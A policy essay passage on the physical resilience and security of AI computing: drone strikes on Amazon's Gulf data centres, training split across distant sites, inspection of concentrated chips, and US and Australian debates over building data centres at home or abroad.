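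The United States could therefore lose its largest AI site and keep most of its capacity. An individual developer is more exposed. SpaceXAI would lose the equivalent of nearly 1.5 million H100s if Colossus 2 went out of action, and other companies' data centres in Texas and Ohio would help little unless they had spare chips to rent. The largest sites are also growing fast, with the record for power capacity at a single site doubling every ten months since mid-2024.

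### The Gulf strikes

Amazon divides each cloud region into availability zones, which are groups of data centres. The zones have separate power supplies and are within about 100 km of each other. A customer can keep copies of its data in two zones so that a fire in one doesn't stop its business. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones took two of the three zones in Amazon's Emirati region offline, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. A customer with copies in those two zones would have lost access to both copies.

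If each of three zones had an independent 2 per cent chance of failing in a year, at least two would fail in the same year about once every 850 years. Iran caused at least two to fail in a single day. Amazon's design was sensible for fires, floods and equipment faults, but all three zones were within range of the same drones. So was Amazon's separate region in another country, Bahrain.

The strikes disrupted about 60 Amazon services, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. Kahn (2026) reports outages in banking and payments, and *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* adds ride sharing and food delivery. Amazon warned that recovery would be "prolonged given the nature of the physical damage" (Bloomberg Government, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). The US military used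 Amazon's cloud to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude but did not disclose whether the strikes affected its operations.

Copies of the data in Europe or India would have protected customers better than a second zone nearby. But banks may not be allowed to keep copies there, because some countries require certain financial data to stay within their borders. Such laws protect the data from foreign courts but leave it exposed to a regional war.

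The damaged buildings were ordinary cloud data centres, so the strikes are only a rough guide to what would happen at a large AI campus. A developer that saved its work elsewhere could resume a training run from the last saved version if it found another site with enough chips and power. However, the strikes are strong evidence that risk calculations should count several sites in one war zone as far fewer.

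### Splitting a training run

A trained model is fairly easy to run across many sites, because each site can run its own copy and answer users independently. Training is harder to spread out because all the chips are working on the same model. The simplest method for distant sites is data parallelism, which gives each site a full copy of the model and a share of the training data. Each site calculates an adjustment to the model from its share. The sites then exchange and combine these adjustments, and apply the same update to every copy before the next round.

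Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a 10-gigawatt training run could be spread across 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas power station with spare capacity. About 4,800 km of fibre would connect them. Each round of calculation would take about five seconds, and Epoch AI allows another quarter of a second for the sites to exchange data, so the network would add at most five days to a 100-day run.

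Distance causes little of that delay, since a signal travels the whole route in 24 milliseconds. The difficulty is the amount of data, because each link would need to carry six petabits per second. Epoch AI estimates that the whole network would cost $410 million on land, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres. Including a site in Europe would take 30 cables with the capacity of Marea, a cable across the Atlantic, so the design suits regions of one country much better than allies on different continents.

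Companies have begun to spread computing across distant sites on a smaller scale. Nvidia tested training a model with 340 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) across two data centres 1,000 km apart. Microsoft has connected its new AI sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta with dedicated fibre. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* gives the availability of land and power as the reason, not security. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses when they can get enough power, because a network of sites needs more engineering and permits and has more parts that can break.

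Training in this way can make a developer more vulnerable to outages. Microsoft's Mark Russinovich explains that if one part of the system is slow, the rest of the chips sit idle until it catches up. In the ten-site example, a run that needed every site would have an 18 per cent chance of interruption in a year, compared with 2 per cent at a single campus. Engineers could restart without the failed site, but spreading out would help only after the restart.

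Google DeepMind has developed a method, Decoupled DiLoCo, that avoids most of the waiting. It divides the chips into groups that each train their own copy of the model and send pieces of it to a central synchroniser in the background. The synchroniser combines the pieces once a minimum number of groups have sent theirs. A group that fails can catch up later.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, 2026) simulated 2.4 million chips that each failed once a year on average, so one failed about every 13 seconds. With all the chips in one group, the system spent only 40 per cent of its time on useful work, even though the group could continue with fewer chips after a failure. With 16 groups, the figure was 86 per cent. In a real run, the team trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four American regions, using connections of only two to five gigabits per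 second, which existing links between data centres can often provide.

That is slow enough for an undersea cable, so training among allies may become practical. But Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt plan is for a model with 72 trillion parameters, 6,000 times as many. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey covering distributed training, concludes that it is still unclear how far apart the sites can be for very large runs.

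Both methods weaken security because they put a full copy of the model at every site or in every group, which gives a thief many places to steal it from, as in the 18 per cent case. Fast connections also undo RAND's proposed limit on how quickly data can leave a site, since a one-terabyte model could be transferred in about a thousandth of a second at six petabits per second. These are private links between the company's own sites, so a thief would still have to get the copy out of the network, but could do so from whichever site had the weakest security.

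### Can inspectors keep up?

Easier inspection is one of the best arguments for concentration. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a system in which governments gather AI chips in monitored facilities, partly because an operator can then cut the power to every chip in a building from one point. This would help if a developer broke an international agreement or lost control of a model, but it would also let a saboteur shut down the whole building's chips from that point.

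Spreading capacity over dozens of large sites wouldn't hide it. The smallest site in Epoch AI's plan would draw 300 megawatts, 30 times the size at which satellites can reliably spot a data centre. Inspecting 23 such sites would require more staff than inspecting one, but a government would know where they are.

Inspectors would have much more trouble if developers could train the most advanced models on thousands of small computers over the ordinary internet. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the largest models trained this way had used about a thousandth as much computing as the leading models. The computing used for internet-based training was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the leading companies, so it would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI doubts it will catch up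 this decade, because volunteers and small companies would struggle to gather enough chips. For now, a country can spread its AI computing widely enough to survive a disaster without making it impossible to inspect.

### At home or among allies?

On 20 November 2026 President Trump said that American companies would face "a tremendous tax" if they built data centres in other countries. He did not say how the tax would work, and *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he had not yet told his officials about the plan. He singled out Finland, where Google had announced a $15 billion investment in three data centres and energy infrastructure in September, and said his administration would not allow it.

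Trump said China would otherwise "take all of them". Rainey (2026), in *Trump Defends Data Centers, Threatens to Tax Companies*, notes that the threat came soon after reports that Nvidia chips had reached China, and that Trump wants the most advanced AI to stay in American hands.

There is a stronger case for building at home than the one he made. American courts and police have authority over everyone at a site in Ohio, officials can inspect it without asking another government, and no foreign state can seize the building or order its staff to hand over a model. The United States can also defend its own territory more easily than a data centre in the Gulf, however strict the licence conditions there. Finland's border of about 1,340 km with Russia is a better reason to worry about Google's plans than anything China has done in Finland.

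But a ban or tax would be a blunt way to keep chips from China, because smugglers have obtained them inside the United States and Chinese companies can probably rent them there. The tax would also fit poorly with BIS's remote-access rule, which took effect a day before Trump spoke. That rule spares American companies some licences for their sites abroad, so the government could end up favouring and taxing the same company.

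Companies may also be unable to build everything at home. Residents' opposition has blocked local permits and become a bottleneck for American data centres, according to ABC News' *Trump says he plans to penalize companies that build data centers* (2026). Trump urged communities to demand payment from developers instead of rejecting projects. If communities still refuse, a tax on foreign sites would leave American companies with less total computing capacity, and some of the customers they couldn't serve would go to foreign competitors.

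Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said American companies have good reason to build abroad. According to Information Age, he said "there's a vulnerability" if all their infrastructure is in the United States. A data centre in Queensland is on a different grid from one in Texas, and most storms or missile attacks that hit one would not reach the other. Both would still share the company's software and administrators, so building abroad protects much more against a blackout or a war than against a faulty software update.

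Allies also want computing for their own protection. Abigail Bradshaw, the head of the Australian Signals Directorate, told a parliamentary inquiry in September that her agency's access to the most advanced models was "entirely reliant on digital connection with the United States". Chris Crozier, a Defence Department official, told the same hearing that the armed forces could not depend on technology based offshore "where someone can have a bad day and turn it off". These fears are reasonable for a country that might lose its undersea cables early in a war.

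Bradshaw's argument mainly supports running finished models in Australia. Information Age's *'Matter of urgency': Govt wants frontier AI training in Australia* (2026) reports that the officials had another reason for wanting companies to train new models there: they hoped it would give the government "access and influence". Bradshaw suggested that Australia could require companies to let it test new models early. Early testing would be valuable to an agency that learns about dangerous AI behaviour largely from news reports and voluntary conversations. Training the models there would also put the newest and most valuable weights in one more country.

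Hosting American computing could also expose Australians to some of the risk of conflicts in which their government might have had little say. An enemy could justify attacking an American-run data centre in Queensland in the same way that Iranian state media justified the attack on one in Bahrain.

A data centre in Australia wouldn't necessarily protect the country from a US government decision either. The Australian Computer Society's chief executive, Prins Ralston, said that if one press conference could cast doubt on the country's AI plans, "we don't have sovereignty. We have a lease." An Australian parliamentary committee has recommended reserving some computing capacity for domestic use, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*. That would help during a chip shortage, but if an American company ran the site, the US government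 could still order it to stop supplying the model.

To keep a model running through such a dispute, Australia would need a copy of the weights that it could run without the company's permission, along with local engineers and spare parts. An American developer would have good reason to refuse to provide that copy, because it could no longer control who had access to it.
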